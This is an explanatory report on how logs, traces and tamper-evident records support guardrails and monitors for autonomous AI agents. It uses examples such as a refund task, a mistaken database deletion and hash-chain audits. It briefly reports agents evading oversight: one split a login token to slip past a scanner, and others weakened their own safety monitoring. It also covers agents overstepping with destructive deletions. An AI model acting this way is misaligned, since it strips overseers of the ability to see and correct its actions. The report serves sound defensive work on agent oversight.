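# Logging and telemetry as prerequisites for controlling autonomous AI agents

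## What agent logs and guardrails are, and why one depends on the other

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command shell, a database, an email account or a payment service. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to a tool, the program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Each request, such as one to run a command or send an email, is a tool call.

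A run is everything one agent saw, wrote and did on one task, from start to finish (engineers also say transcript or trajectory). Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, write a run as a sequence. The user makes a request $u$, and the agent has a set of tools $T$. It proposes an action $a_1$, receives an observation $o_1$ once the action has taken place (the output of a command, say), proposes $a_2$, and continues to the last step $L$:

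$$\tau = (u, T, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \dots, (a_L, o_L))$$

A guardrail is a rule or classifier outside the agent that judges a proposed action and can allow it, send it to a person or block it. A line in the agent's instructions that forbids deleting customer data is not a guardrail in this sense, because it works only if the agent follows it. A guardrail can be as simple as a list of forbidden commands, or it can be a second language model.

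Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users accepted 93% of these prompts. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier first. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block,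 the agent is told why and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system brings in a person.

### One refund as a log, a trace and a metric

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to an open standard for collecting such data, divides it into logs, traces and metrics. A refund task in Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, is short enough to show all three. A customer wants money back for a defective product, and several agents share the work. In under a second, four things happen:

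1. A planning agent splits the request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a final verification.
2. A policy agent finds that the customer is eligible, and gives the reason and the amount.
3. The system warns that the policy agent's answer has the wrong field names. The refund service expects a "refund reason code", and the answer has only a "reason".
4. A tool agent calls the refund service, which rejects the call because the reason code is missing.

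The log lists these events, each with its time, the agent concerned and a message. A single entry seldom has much context. An engineer who read only the last entry would look for a fault in the tool agent.

A trace records the same steps in the form of linked spans. A span is one timed step, such as a single model call or tool call, with a link to the step that caused it. The first span covers the whole refund and the others are nested under it, so an engineer can follow the links back from the rejected call to the policy agent's answer, where the fault began. In conventional software, the form of the messages between services is mostly fixed in advance, but an agent generates its inputs and outputs as it runs, so Wang and colleagues count the content of each step as an essential part of the trace.

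A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the share of refund calls that failed in the past hour. This refund counts as one of those failures. If the field names changed on Tuesday, the metric would rise that day, but an engineer couldn't tell from it which field caused the failures.

The same scheme fits agents in general. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a five-agent system whose telemetry maps onto OpenTelemetry's naming scheme. Each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span, while token use and duration become metrics. The guardrail's own verdict is easy to leave out, but *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of finding faults from telemetry, argues that a trace must include guardrail decisions to be good enough for diagnosis. It records each decision as its own span. A typical run in that study has tens to a few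 hundred spans. In the refund example, the guardrail's span would come just before the call to the refund service.

The refund is an easy case because it failed with an error message. Many actions that guardrails exist to stop cause no error. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent whose user wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one. Every tool call returns a success code, so software that looks for errors in the log would find nothing wrong, even though the agent made the calls in an order the user had ruled out.

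### Checking an action beforehand and reviewing the run afterwards

A guardrail that runs before execution receives the request, the tools, the history so far and one proposed action, while a review afterwards has the completed run. Zheng and colleagues trained one small model to do both jobs, so they differ less in technology than in what information is available and when. The guardrail has to return a decision while the agent waits, without knowing what the action will lead to. The review can run more slowly, but it comes too late to stop the action.

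How much this matters depends on whether the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 small tasks, each run three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. In the order-processing tasks, for instance, every change left a permanent record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct it but not erase the record of the change. Repair after the end of the run raised the share of runs with a correct final result from 25% to 99%, but the share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%. Letting a detector interrupt runs partway raised that share to 87.5%, and in the remaining failures a harmful action had become irreversible before the next check. The detector caught all 72 faults with no false alarms, probably more because the faults were planted than because it would do as well on live traffic. The limit on late repair is more general, because even a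 perfect detector can't make an irreversible action reversible.

This is a reason to check actions beforehand, but checking each one by itself can miss a problem that only shows across several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that year in which an agent split a login token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. The sequence was unacceptable, even though each step could have passed a check by itself. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, which falls somewhere between checking actions beforehand and reviewing logs afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' actions, likewise lists guardrails before execution, monitors during it and verification of traces afterwards as parts of one system.

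Reviews afterwards also supply something that the check beforehand needs, namely a stock of real actions that somebody has judged.

### What a guardrail can and cannot do without records

A guardrail can work without logs. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* shows, in a few dozen lines of code, a guardrail that stops a customer-support agent from doing mathematics homework. A second model decides whether the user's message is a homework question, and if it is, the program halts the run, whether or not anyone stores the verdict. A rule that blocks the deletion of a production database works without a log too, so a company that has no logs yet should not wait for them before switching such a rule on.

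Without records, the company cannot validate the guardrail, tune it or explain its decisions. These three tasks require different records, though people often lump them together as "you need logs for guardrails".

Validating a guardrail means measuring how often it correctly judges the actions it has to check in use. That takes a sample of those actions, the guardrail's verdict on each, and an independent judgement of whether each was acceptable. The sample has to include actions the guardrail allowed, because its misses are among them. Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second sample was small because each example required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone to capture and label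 it.

A company can learn something about its guardrail from invented cases, without logs from ordinary use. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to smuggle out data, and its classifier missed 5.7% of them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command planted in it. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. But the classifier's miss rate was three times as high on real overreaching actions as on the synthetic attempts. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of action, but I would not want to infer one figure from the other. Invented attacks also can't show how often the guardrail will interrupt a particular company's legitimate work. Validating a guardrail on real traffic requires records of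 that traffic.

Tuning a guardrail requires knowing whether each change helped, so the old and new versions have to be run on the same stored actions. If the guardrail gives a score, the record has to include it along with the verdict. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a fast filter and a slower model that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Users would have noticed the drop in interruptions without any records, but the rise in misses shows up only on a fixed set of labelled actions. Tuning also needs a continuing supply of records, because agents, tools and tasks change, while a first validation can use a single sample. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has kept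 adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions. A company unsure of a new guardrail can collect such records by running it in log-only mode before letting it block anything.

An error rate cannot explain why a guardrail stopped a particular deployment or allowed a particular deletion. That requires a decision record, which is a log entry showing what the guardrail was shown, which version judged it, its score, its verdict and what followed. A complete transcript of the run is not a substitute, because it can include material the guardrail never received. Anthropic's classifier, for example, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and the output of tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The guardrail may also give no reason for its verdict. The fast filter answers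 only yes or no, so for an action that clears it, the input, the version and the answer are all there is to record about the verdict. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that detailed agent logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

A company can therefore meet one of these needs without meeting another. If it has a labelled sample but no decision records, it can estimate the guardrail's error rate but can't explain why the guardrail blocked a particular action. Full decision records without labels show what information the guardrail received for each decision, but not how many dangerous actions it allowed.

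### The running example

In this invented example, a company's operations agent restarts servers, changes settings, queries databases and sends emails, making 200,000 tool calls a month. Of these, 100 (0.05%) are unacceptable, meaning the company would have refused them if asked. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 0.5% false alarm rate checks every call.

- Recall is the share of unacceptable actions that the guardrail flags.
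- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact unacceptable.

Recall, the false alarm rate and precision are shares of different groups of actions, and mixing up the groups is the most common way to misread a guardrail's test results. Recall is the share of unacceptable actions that the guardrail flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are unacceptable. It depends on how rare unacceptable actions are as well as on the guardrail, so the same guardrail, with the same recall and false alarm rate, can have high precision at one company and low precision at another. Some sources call the false alarm rate the false positive rate. Some also report a false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall, so a recall of 90% means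 a false negative rate of 10%.

The guardrail's two rates are close to real ones. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, though it caught fewer, 83%, of the 52 real overreaching actions. Its false alarm rate on employees' tool calls was 0.4%. The figure of 100 unacceptable calls has no such support. Zheng and colleagues say that unsafe actions are rare in real use but give no number. The example also assumes an exact count of unacceptable calls, which no real company has. An operations team would know about the ones somebody had found and would have to estimate the rest.

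## Deciding what to record and where to capture it

The company in the running example has to decide what the log should contain and which software should write it before it can measure a guardrail on its operations agent's tool calls. In their November 2026 survey of agent log research, Wang and colleagues split this decision into where, what and how to log.

Software can capture records at three levels, and one system can cover all of them. It can log the whole run, so that all the events in it share an identifier. It can log each call to a model or a tool. It can also log communication, meaning messages between agents, task handovers and exchanges with outside services.

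"What" covers five kinds of information:

- Context: which agent acted, in what state, and how it relates to other agents in the run.
- Inputs and results: a prompt and its response, or a tool's arguments and what the tool returned.
- Runtime metadata: times, delays, token counts and cost.
- Reasoning: plans or justifications that the agent wrote out.
- Permissions: the agent's access rights and the limits on them.

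Operators can record an agent's activity with code inside the agent's own software or by intercepting it at the agent's boundary with other systems. That boundary could be the database, the operating system or a gateway, which is a server that relays the agent's requests to models and tools.

### Which information existing systems leave out

Most of the logging systems in the survey record inputs, outputs, timing and context, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to effort. Software can copy the ordinary details from a call as it happens, but someone has to set up the logging of the agent's reasons and access rights alongside the action. Missing records are hard to replace later. The tool Watson, for example, reconstructs candidate reasoning from the rest of the run, which gives an investigator a plausible account but no evidence of what the agent wrote.

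If an agent deletes the wrong customer accounts, it may have misread the request or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a document. The tool call can be identical in both cases. The text the agent wrote before the call may help an investigator tell which happened, but the stated reason may not be what drove the agent's choice, so the text is worth checking against what the agent had read. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from its classifier, but a company can do that and still log the prose for people to read later.

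Without permission data, an investigator can't tell whether the agent got around a restriction or used access rights that were too broad. The company has a security hole to close in the first case, but in the second an administrator should narrow the agent's rights instead.

Logs of communication between agents are patchy too. According to the survey, they need to cover both ends of an exchange and also preserve who passed what to whom. For example, a planning agent might be told to delete accounts "from the October demo" and hand the job to a database agent as "delete the demo accounts". If the two agents' logs share no identifier, an investigator may not be able to match the records of this handover among dozens of similar ones, and so may not find out where the restriction was lost.

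Wang and colleagues also find in their survey that most systems log only from inside the agent's software. These logs have plenty of context but can miss what happens elsewhere. Logs captured at the boundary show outside effects, but these are hard to trace to a particular run. They name only two systems that combine both kinds of log, Agent-Sentry and a design built around "Agent Execution Records".

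### AgentTrace and AgentSight

Two research systems show the contrast well. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that logs from inside. It replaces the agent's public methods (the functions that other code can call) with wrappers, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. Each time something calls a method, the wrapper does the following:

1. It logs the start, with the method's name, the time and a summary of the arguments.
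2. It runs the original method.
3. If the result contains a marked-off passage of reasoning, it logs that passage as a separate event.
4. It logs the completion, with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, it logs the error and passes it on unchanged.

AgentTrace also patches common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so that calls through them produce their own spans. Shared identifiers link all these records, so an engineer can follow a piece of reasoning to the method call and then to the database query. The summaries make deletions harder to investigate because they may omit the exact condition in the command, which determines which rows are deleted. The database span may include that condition, but only if the agent used one of the patched libraries.

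AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because a successful call usually produces two events and the software exports them in batches in the background. They report no measurement, but a company can measure the overhead itself by timing the same tasks with the wrappers on and off.

AgentSight monitors an agent from outside the application using eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small monitoring programs to a running system. According to Wang and colleagues, it attaches probes at the encryption library to capture traffic to and from the language model, and at the kernel, the core of the operating system, to observe what the agent's processes do. It then tries to match the prompts to the system events.

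The difference matters if the agent starts a cleanup script from the shell and the script deletes the records. AgentTrace can log the agent's call to the shell, but its patches apply only to the agent's own Python process, so it doesn't record what the script does as a separate program. AgentSight's kernel probes can detect the process that the script starts, but working out which user request led to that process is harder. AlSayyad and colleagues criticise AgentSight for this weak link between what the agent infers and what the system executes. They are describing a competing design, but the survey also finds that boundary logs need extra work to attribute events to agents.

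Capturing data at the boundary also avoids some of the engineering work of logging from inside an agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes that work for one framework. Engineers have to find suitable places to attach the code, map the framework's operations to standard names, test the output and keep all of it working as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the result. For boundary capture, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of its eBPF tool on 30 October. The tool collects telemetry from running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

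A gateway is another possible capture point. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, concedes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway does not capture a complete agent trace. Local planning, local tools and any calls that bypass the gateway need logging elsewhere. For the operations agent, a reasonable plan is to log every tool call from inside the agent and keep independent logs at the systems where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as the production database and the email server.

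### What OpenTelemetry's agent spans contain

A company that logs in two places needs the same names in both. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply names and meanings for the fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for invoking an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one for executing a tool. The main fields are these:

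| Span | Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if someone turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking an agent | Operation, provider, agent name, ID and version, conversation ID, model, token counts, error type | System instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions |
| Executing a tool | Operation, tool name, type and description, call ID, error type | Arguments, result |

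OpenTelemetry leaves message content, tool arguments and tool results unrecorded by default because the content is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or raise regulatory problems. These are good reasons, but the default is a poor fit for controlling agents. An investigator would know that the agent had used a database tool but not which command it ran.

The conventions offer two ways to keep messages. A company can put them on the span itself, which OpenTelemetry considers best where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in testing. In production, it recommends storing them separately, with their own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. A common format for those references is still on the conventions' to-do list, so for now each company has to choose its own.

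Neither span has a field for permissions or for the person the agent is acting for, so a company has to add these fields itself.

The conventions do help with the survey's communication gap. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting the two. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an overview by a database vendor, explains that the agent and the tool's server used to produce two unconnected traces. With the conventions added in version 1.39, the server's span appears under the agent's if both sides pass the trace identifier along.

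As of late 2026 the conventions are not stable. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June. On 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release in that repository, according to TrueFoundry's Wang, and the monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) mention no stable release through October. Field names have changed before; version 1.37, for instance, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name finds nothing in newer logs, which is easy to mistake for a lack of activity. It makes sense to store the version of the conventions with each entry and to rerun saved searches after every upgrade.

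I don't think this is a reason to wait. Greptime argues that the core concepts have settled, though names may change. Support is also spreading. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform in October as a public beta.

### One database deletion, field by field

Suppose a support manager asks the operations agent to remove the 40 test accounts from an October demo. The agent counts 52 customers whose names contain "test" and proposes deleting them all. The guardrail allows the deletion, but 12 of the deleted accounts belong to paying customers whose names also contain those letters, such as a record label called Greatest Hits.

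The table below shows a full log entry for that tool call and, for each field, the question that nobody could answer from the entry without it.

| Field | Logged value | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | 3 November 2026, proposed 14:07:22, executed 14:07:24 UTC | Did the deletion happen before or after the last backup? |
| Run and step | Run 8831, step 14 | What else did the agent do on the same task? |
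| Agent and model | ops-agent 2.3, with the exact model version | Which other runs used the same version and need checking? |
| Request | "Please remove the 40 test accounts from the October demo" | Did the agent go beyond what the user wanted? |
| Earlier observation | Step 13, the count query returned 52 | Did the agent have a warning that something was wrong? |
| Stated reasoning | "All accounts with 'test' in the name are demo accounts" | Did the agent misunderstand, or follow an instruction from elsewhere? |
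| Tool and target | `run_sql`, production customer database | Did the agent act on real data or on a test copy? |
| Arguments | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE name LIKE '%test%'` | Which accounts did the command select? |
| Requester | The support manager, who has read-only database access | Who asked, and could that person have deleted the accounts directly? |
| Account used | Service account `ops-agent` | Whose credentials did the database accept? |
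| Permission | Delete rights on customer accounts, which the database team granted on 9 September for a migration, with no end date | Did the agent get around a restriction, or use rights it should no longer have had? |
| Approval | None | Did anyone agree to this particular deletion? |
| Guardrail verdict | Allowed, with a link to the decision record | Did the guardrail misjudge the call, or never receive it? |
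| Result | Success, 52 rows deleted | Did the command run, and how much did it delete? |
| Duration and cost | 0.3 seconds, and 2,140 tokens for the model call that proposed it | Are calls like this getting slower or more expensive? |
| Database's own log | Transaction 90177, account `ops-agent`, 52 rows | Does an independent record agree with the agent's software? |

Four of the rows concern authority, because "the agent was authorised" can mean several things. The service account had the right to delete customers, so a log with only the account name would make the deletion look legitimate. With the other rows, an investigator can see that a leftover permission let a support manager use the agent to do what she could not do herself. The company should revoke that permission whatever it decides about the guardrail.

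By default, OpenTelemetry would record very little of this. The log would show that ops-agent used `run_sql` at 14:07, that the call took 0.3 seconds and that it produced no error. Turning on content capture would add the request, the count of 52, the arguments, the result and any reasoning the model returned. The company's own engineers would have to add the requester, the account, the permission, the approval and the guardrail's output.

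The last row comes from the database, and someone has to be able to match it to the right tool call. One way is for the agent's software to add the call's identifier to the SQL command as a comment. The identifier then also appears in the database's log if the database logs the full text of commands.

The software should write the entry in stages, starting when the agent proposes the action. If it waits for the result, a blocked action or a call that crashes halfway may leave no entry. The entry doesn't need a copy of the deleted customer data, because the command and the row count are enough to explain what happened, and the accounts should be restored from backups.

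### Why sampling works for performance and fails for breaches

An AI coding agent's telemetry is "a wall of text" that is expensive to store, according to *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry. The usual remedy is sampling, which keeps a random share of the records and discards the rest. The simplest version, described in the documentation for Observe's monitoring product (*Manage application data volume*), keeps one trace in ten and reduces the volume by 90%.

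This works well for performance. Suppose that 2% of the operations agent's 200,000 monthly calls fail and the company keeps about 20,000 of them. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate will usually land between 1.8% and 2.2%. The true range is somewhat wider, since calls in the same run tend to fail together, but it's good enough to notice that something has broken.

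If each of the 100 unacceptable calls is in a different run, the company keeps about 10 of them. An estimate of the monthly total scaled up from those records could fall anywhere from about 40 to 160. A larger problem is that an investigator usually wants the record of one particular action, such as the deletion above, and there is a 90% chance that the company did not keep it.

Sampling individual spans is even worse. Observe advises against it because incomplete traces are difficult to debug. They also make breaches that take several steps difficult to investigate. In the OpenAI incident where an agent split a login token into two pieces, if each piece had its own tool call, keeping one span in ten at random would preserve both calls only 1% of the time.

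A company can do better by waiting until each run has finished and keeping every run with an error or a guardrail alert, but it can still lose the breaches that the guardrail missed. Many breaches produce no error, as with the cancelled medical appointment. In the running example, the guardrail flags about 1,090 calls, of which 90 are unacceptable, and misses another 10 unacceptable calls. Suppose the company keeps all the flagged runs and one in ten of the others. If the misses are in separate runs with no alerts, it will keep one of them on average, and there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that it keeps none. In that case it would have 90 catches and no misses on file, and could easily conclude that the guardrail catches everything. Uneven sampling also distorts ordinary metrics, as Observe warns, so the company should calculate those metrics before it discards anything.

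It is better to keep the entry for every tool call and sample only the performance detail around it, such as the timing of each model call. Legal duties aside, storing every entry is usually affordable, since 200,000 calls a month at 5 kilobytes each take up 1 gigabyte.

Most of the logged text tends to be model inputs, because an agent usually resends the whole history at each step. If every step of a 100-step run adds the same amount of text, logging each input in full stores 5,050 steps' worth of text instead of 100. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards removes the duplication without losing anything. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow message content to be stored separately in this way, and they recommend running the code that uploads it even for spans that sampling discards.

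Sampling read-only calls as well could leave important events unrecorded, even though these calls change nothing. A query that copies out customer data is read-only, and so was the count that returned 52 instead of 40.

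## Keeping the log complete and out of the agent's reach

Keeping every tool call's entry helps only if the entries reach the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody could have noticed the gap from the agent's log alone.

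Most agent logs have no such counterpart. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. It also found a logging gap that the researchers had not created themselves. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Unrecorded refusals, caused by either multiple calls or a faulty argument, occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, but the log understates what the model attempted, so anyone who tests a guardrail on that log will test it on too few attempts.

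### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that have an entry in its log. To estimate it, the company needs a record that the agent's software doesn't write, such as the database's log, the cloud provider's log of account activity or a network log of outgoing connections.

Suppose the production database logged 12,000 write commands from the operations agent's account in November, and the agent's log has 11,970. It looks as if 30 entries are missing. Matching the commands one by one gives a different answer:

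| Where the command appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Both logs | 11,940 |
| Only the database's log | 60 |
| Only the agent's log | 30 |

The agent's log is missing 60 of the 12,000 commands the database recorded, so its coverage is 99.5%. The missing commands might come from a script that the agent started, or from an engineer who borrowed its account. The 30 entries that appear only in the agent's log might be commands that failed before they reached the database, or records of things that never happened. Someone has to look into both groups. Matching the two logs is easy if each SQL command includes the call's identifier. Otherwise it depends on times and command text, which can't distinguish two identical commands sent a second apart.

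Overall coverage can be high even if one route has none. If all 60 missing commands came from one cleanup script, the company has no record of anything that script does, so it should calculate coverage separately for each tool and route. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. For the operations agent, 0.1% would be 200 calls a month, twice the number of unacceptable calls. Some gaps are documented. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's monitoring system covers requests through its Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface. A developer who switched from Responses to Chat Completions could lose the monitoring without noticing any change in the agent.

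Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 agent records in one place, then asked language models whether the altered and original records were genuine. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

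Dai and colleagues then compared the records with a separate ledger. A proxy between the agent's software and the model logged every request and reply, while another program logged every process started and every file changed. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the agent's record were inventions or rewrites. With rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the ledger captured all the model's traffic, so a company with only a database log for comparison should expect to find fewer alterations.

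Comparing two records cannot reveal an action that is missing from both. Zhao points out that this makes a claim about an agent easier to refute than to support. For example, one delivered email with no approval refutes the claim that a person approves every external email, provided the log of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires a record that every external email must pass through, and an approval for each one.

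The company can also plant test actions in ordinary runs. The agent might insert a marked row into a test table, send a marked email to an internal address, and start a script that requests a marked web page. A separate program then checks whether each marker reaches the log within five minutes, along with the arguments and the run's identifier. If 300 planted actions all arrive, the loss rate on those routes is probably below 1%, because at a 1% loss rate all 300 would arrive only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This result applies only to the tested routes. The company can use the unexplained commands in the database's log to choose which routes to add.

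Zhao proposes a harder test of the auditing method, so far untried, in which testers plant known violations, delete some of the records, and check whether the audit's verdicts are still correct. In daily use, a missing marker should trigger an alarm immediately, and the company should decide in advance whether the agent may keep working without a log.

### Why the agent must not control its log

An agent can damage its log without a hidden motive. If someone asks the operations agent to free disk space on a full server, old log files are an obvious thing to delete. An attacker could also plant instructions in a document telling the agent to delete them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks. Telling the agent to leave the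 log alone isn't enough, because an instruction doesn't stop the agent from changing or deleting it.

The agent should therefore have no credentials that can edit or delete log entries, change what its software records, or stop the program that collects the entries. Its software needs permission only to add entries. The collector should run on a machine the agent can't administer and store the entries in a separate cloud account. Indirect rights matter too, because an operations agent that can change access permissions could give itself the right to delete logs.

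Dai and colleagues built this separation into their tests. The two programs that wrote the ledger had their own database roles, and each agent ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside firms that test its unreleased models for a similar arrangement. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the keys for using the model should stay outside the environment. An agent with a key and an open network could call the model directly, and a logging proxy would not record the exchange.

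Separation protects entries that have already arrived. The agent's software can still send a false entry or none at all, so the company also needs the independent records. People with administrator rights over the log can still change it.

### Making later changes visible

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the text. Changing one letter gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

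$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine and adds a sequence number to each hash, so a checking program can tell a missing entry from an edited one.

The customer deletion from earlier produces a chain of three entries. The hashes are invented and four characters long, and the starting value is 0000.

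| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count query returned 52 customers | H(0000, entry 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Command deleted 52 customers | H(7c1e, entry 2) = b94a |
| 3 | Agent emailed the support manager that the job was done | H(b94a, entry 3) = 2f60 |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the mistake and changes "deleted 52" to "deleted 40".

1. A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 from 7c1e and the new text. It gets 51d3 instead of b94a, so the edit shows.
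2. The administrator replaces b94a with 51d3. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 fails, because its stored hash depends on b94a.
3. The administrator recomputes the hash of entry 3 and stores the result, e807. Every entry now passes.

Nobody can detect the finished rewrite from the hash chain alone. But someone outside the administrator's control who already has the original final hash, 2f60, can detect it because the log now ends in e807. The company must therefore keep a copy of the latest hash where the administrator can't change it.

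The lodged hash also exposes a shortened log. If the administrator removes entry 3, the other two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents that design genetic material, notes that the start of any valid chain is also valid, so its checking program accepts a separately held count of entries as well as the hash. If the log has grown since the last lodging, a checker can also use the count to find the entry to compare with the lodged hash.

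A secret key is a partial alternative. If calculating each hash requires a key, someone who can edit the log but lacks the key can't carry out steps 2 and 3. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on such a chain, 100 times each, and detected all of them. The tests included removing an entry from the middle of the log but not cutting entries off the end, which a key doesn't help detect. Anyone who holds the key can also rewrite the whole log.

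The lodging place can be cheap, since only the hash has to leave the company and it contains no readable customer data. It could be a storage service that refuses deletions until a set date, or a timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time. Who controls it matters, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an append-only log run by the same organisation still requires outsiders to trust that organisation. The interval between lodgings matters too, because anything logged since the last one can still be changed unnoticed. The operations agent makes about 280 calls an hour, so lodging the hash hourly leaves up to about 280 calls exposed, and lodging it every minute leaves about five.

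In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of 200,000, the company supplies about 18 hashes, which the checker uses to recompute the root. With a chain, the checker would have to work through every later entry. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website security certificates, works this way. A chain is simpler and is enough for a company that checks its own log from start to finish. A tree is worth the extra work when customers or auditors need to check single entries without seeing the rest.

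Both methods show whether anyone changed the log after the hash was lodged. They can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every action. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent's software a hash chain and making it write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparison with the outside ledger exposed the false record every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, states that completeness is not one of the system's goals. A buyer whose vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs" should therefore also ask which record is kept independently of the agent's software.

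### Linking records across agents and contractors

Suppose the operations agent passes some work to other agents, and an outside contractor runs the company's email service. Each organisation controls part of the evidence, so the company needs shared identifiers to link its logs to outside records as well.

| Record | Who controls it | Link to the tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' log | The company's security team | Run and call identifiers, passed on at every handover |
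| Database's log | The company's database team | Call identifier in a comment on the SQL command |
| Email log | The contractor | Message identifier, copied into the agents' log |
| Stored model requests and replies | The model provider | Response identifier, copied into the agents' log |

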